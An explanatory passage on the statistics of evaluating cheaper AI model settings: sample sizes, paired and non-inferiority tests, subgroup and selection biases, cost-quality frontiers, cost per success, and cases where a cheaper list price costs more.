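To detect a difference d between two settings, each tested on its own tasks, an operator needs about

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·s²/d²

tasks per setting, where s is the standard deviation of a single result. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a solve rate p, s² is p·(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80%.

Running both settings on the same tasks requires fewer tasks than testing each on a separate set, because the tasks on which they agree cancel out. If they disagree on a share q of tasks, detecting a difference of d in success rate takes roughly (1.96 + 0.84)²·q/d² tasks, at 5% significance and 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing these paired differences and calculating the sample size in advance.

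| Difference to detect | Tasks per setting |
|---|---|
| Solve rate falls from 80% to 77%, separate tasks | 2,800 |
| The same fall, shared tasks, settings disagree on a tenth | 870 |
| Cost falls by 20%, standard deviation equal to the mean cost | 390 |
| Cost falls by 20%, standard deviation twice the mean cost | 1,570 |

A trial with 390 separate tasks per setting therefore has an 80% chance of confirming the saving but less than a 20% chance of detecting the loss in quality, even though the loss may matter more. If a task costs 20 cents, the cheaper setting saves 4 cents per task, or $4 per 100 tasks. Three extra failures per 100 tasks outweigh that saving if each failure costs more than $1.33.

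The last row matters for reasoning models. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard deviation of cost per query was more than twice the mean on several tasks for models such as GPT-5.2. Such variation makes savings harder to prove, although sharing tasks reduces this number too.

A small pilot is weak evidence that a cheaper setting has kept its quality. If both settings pass 16 of 17 tasks, the 95% interval for each pass rate runs from about 73% to 99%, so the cheaper one could still be 20 points worse.

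Reported error margins can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes recent research as finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the test needs four times as many tasks to reach the reported precision. One way to underestimate the error is to count four runs on each of 200 tasks as 800 tasks.

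### Testing for "no worse"

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the settings are equal. A small trial usually provides too little evidence to reject that assumption, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test for claims of equal quality at lower cost. This test assumes that the cheaper setting is worse by at least a stated margin, and rejects that assumption only if the whole 95% interval for the loss in quality lies below the margin.

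Suppose that two settings run on 870 shared tasks, disagree on 87, and must stay within a margin of 3 points:

| Tasks only the old setting solved | Tasks only the cheaper setting solved | Loss | 95% interval for the loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 43 | 0.1 points | −2.0 to 2.2 | Passes |
| 50 | 37 | 1.5 points | −0.6 to 3.6 | Fails |

In the second case, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the cheaper setting fails because a loss of 3.6 points is still plausible. If the two settings are equal in quality, the cheaper one has an 80% chance of passing with 870 shared tasks.

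The tester has to fix the margin, the largest acceptable loss of quality, before seeing the data. An operator who has set a price for an error can calculate it by dividing the saving per task by that price. With a saving of 4 cents and an error price of $2.50, the margin is 1.6 percentage points, and testing for it takes about 3,100 tasks run at both settings. At Zellinger and Thomson's medical price of $333, the margin shrinks to 0.012 points. If the settings still disagree on a tenth of tasks, the test needs 54 million tasks, so no hospital could prove by testing alone that such a small saving is worthwhile.

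Margins from other fields do not apply to AI systems. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with that of a trial of lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia, which allowed a margin of 8 percentage points. An operator who accepted an 8-point loss to save 4 cents per request would be valuing each error at 50 cents.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed versions of coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points, or about 16 tasks. The compressed model with 3 billion parameters passed easily. Those with 1.5 and 7 billion narrowly missed the usual 5% standard, with p-values of 0.051 after a correction for testing several sizes.

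*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an efficiency gain as a new method that passes a non-inferiority test on its results and uses less of at least one resource. Resource use counts as lower only if the 95% interval for the paired difference (new minus old) lies entirely below zero. Operators could reasonably ask for the same evidence when a vendor promises savings "without loss of quality".

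### Losses in one group

Suppose a cheaper setting fails 10 percentage points more often on legal questions, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and does just as well on everything else. The average success rate then falls by one point. Detecting that fall takes about 7,800 tasks run on both settings if the settings disagree on a tenth of them. Testing legal questions separately takes only about 150, even if the settings disagree on a fifth of them. An operator who suspects that quality has dropped on one kind of task should therefore test many tasks of that kind instead of copying the mix of everyday traffic.

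Checking many groups makes false alarms likely. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the operator should take a second sample before reversing a change because of one bad group. If the cheaper setting must pass a non-inferiority test in every group, it can fail even when its quality is truly equal in all of them. With an 80% chance of passing in each of five groups, it passes all five only 33% of the time.

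### The best of many tries

An optimiser that tries many cheap configurations will tend to pick one that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 configurations all solve 80% of tasks, and the operator tests each on a separate set of 200 tasks. The highest score will be about 85% on average. The operator can remove this bias by retesting the winner on new tasks.

The same bias builds up when a system keeps changing itself. *TAME* (2026) studied a loop that edits a prompt and keeps the edits that score better on a small sample. When any improvement was enough, the loop accepted 12 edits per run, 45% of which brought no gain on the separate test set. In seven of ten runs, the prompt's score at some point fell more than 2 points below that of an earlier prompt. Requiring an improvement of at least one standard error prevented such falls and gave almost the same final gain (3.4 points instead of 3.7)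 with a third of the edits. A margin of two standard errors was too strict, as the loop accepted no edits in two of the ten runs and ended 2 points lower.

Leaderboards have this problem too. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public model comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Comparing whole frontiers

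A router or a team builder offers many operating points, so comparing two systems means comparing two curves. The simplest method is to fix a budget and compare accuracy there. This answers the operator's question directly, provided that nobody picks the budget to suit one system, as Cai and colleagues seem to have done for AgentBalance. Fixing an accuracy and comparing costs doesn't work for a system that never reaches the target.

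Researchers often use the area under the curve instead. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) gives the formula for one version, the average quality over a range of costs:

AIQ = (1/(c_max − c_min)) · ∫ q(c) dc,

where q(c) is the frontier's quality at cost c and the integral runs from c_min to c_max. This works when both systems cover the same range. When they don't, someone has to fill in the missing part.

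In an invented example, system X costs 1 to 10 cents per task and its quality rises from 70% to 82% over that range, while system Y costs 10 to 40 cents and rises from 80% to 90%. X can stay at 82% beyond 10 cents, so it averages 80.6% from 1 to 40 cents. Y has no measurements below 10 cents, so the ranking depends on how its curve is extended. The auction paper extends such a curve to the lowest cost and quality in the comparison, here 1 cent and 70%, which gives Y an average of 82.7%, higher than X's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) starts its frontiers at zero cost and zero accuracy, because an operator can always choose not to run an agent. That gives Y an average of 75.5%, lower than X's. Researchers should therefore run both systems at the same budgets or leave out the area under the curve.

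*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a router may also get a high area score because its large model is strong, even if it sends that model the wrong queries. Comparing the router with a random mix of the same models removes most of this advantage.

When the budget is loose, a router can also overspend without its accuracy revealing it. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found that several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4 as the budget grew, while an ideal router that knew the results in advance used it for fewer than 20%. Like the oracle router for effort levels, this ideal router overstates what a real one could save.

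### Cost per success

A single number for each configuration would avoid curves altogether. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt at a problem by the probability that it succeeds:

v = C/R.

If attempts are independent, a model with success rate R needs 1/R attempts on average to solve a problem. Erol and colleagues also include a human expert as an option, assume the expert is always right, and take the cheapest option for each problem. By this measure, the cost of solving a MATH-500 problem halved every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. Majority voting over three or four answers, a common way to raise accuracy, did not lower the cost per success on any of their six benchmarks.

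The independence assumption fails if the operator uses a benchmark's average success rate. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is 50%, which suggests two attempts per success. But after one failure, nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, and solving every task would take an average of 5.6 attempts per task. Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the ratio separately for each problem, although that takes many runs per problem.

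Huang measured the effect with recorded runs of an OpenHands coding agent on 500 software problems, assuming a check that recognises success:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task | Cost per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | – |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

An operator should compare the last column with the price of an error. One who would pay $5 to avoid a failure should stop after two attempts, even though the average cost at four attempts is still only $1.32.

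A low cost per success can also hide a total loss of quality. Erol and colleagues calculated that a small Llama model that only guesses on GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, costs 0.02 cents per success, against $8.07 for the best real model, OpenAI's o1. Most of the $8.07 is the expert's fee for questions that o1 could not solve, since the figure fell to $4.24 with Indian wages. The guesser comes out ahead only because the formula assigns no cost to wrong answers. If errors are given a cost, as in Zellinger and Thomson's reward, o1 becomes the better choice once an error costs more than about 51 cents. Erol and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for failures or requiring several successes in a row.

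### When the cheaper model costs more

The saving needs checking too, because a model with a lower list price may use enough extra tokens to cost more. Chen and colleagues compared eight reasoning models in pairs on nine kinds of task, and in 21.8% of the 252 comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more in total. In the revised version of May 2026, which covers 12 tasks, including work by agents, the share was 32%. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more.

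Most of the difference comes from hidden reasoning. On one competition problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Their most extreme case, a 28-fold gap, is less informative because it compares Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 running without extended reasoning.

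List prices are a better guide to actual cost when most tokens are input. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for tool calls, input made up 58% to 86% of the cost for most models. Ranking the models by measured cost gave the same order as ranking them by list price, except that the two cheapest swapped places. An operator can find the actual cost by running a few hundred typical queries and checking the bill.

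### What a public leaderboard found

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. The software around the model mattered as much as the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent that cost $171 scored 2 points higher than one that cost $1,577.

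In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but the count includes ties. If effort made no difference, scores would be equal or lower at least half the time by chance, so the result is better evidence of a small average gain than of harm.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now covers 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models so it can study reliability instead. On SciCode, two agents both scored 9.2%, one for $111 and the other for $1.74. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after the team corrected the grades by hand. Running more tasks would not have revealed these grading errors, so operators should read a sample of failed and passed runs before they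 trust a comparison.
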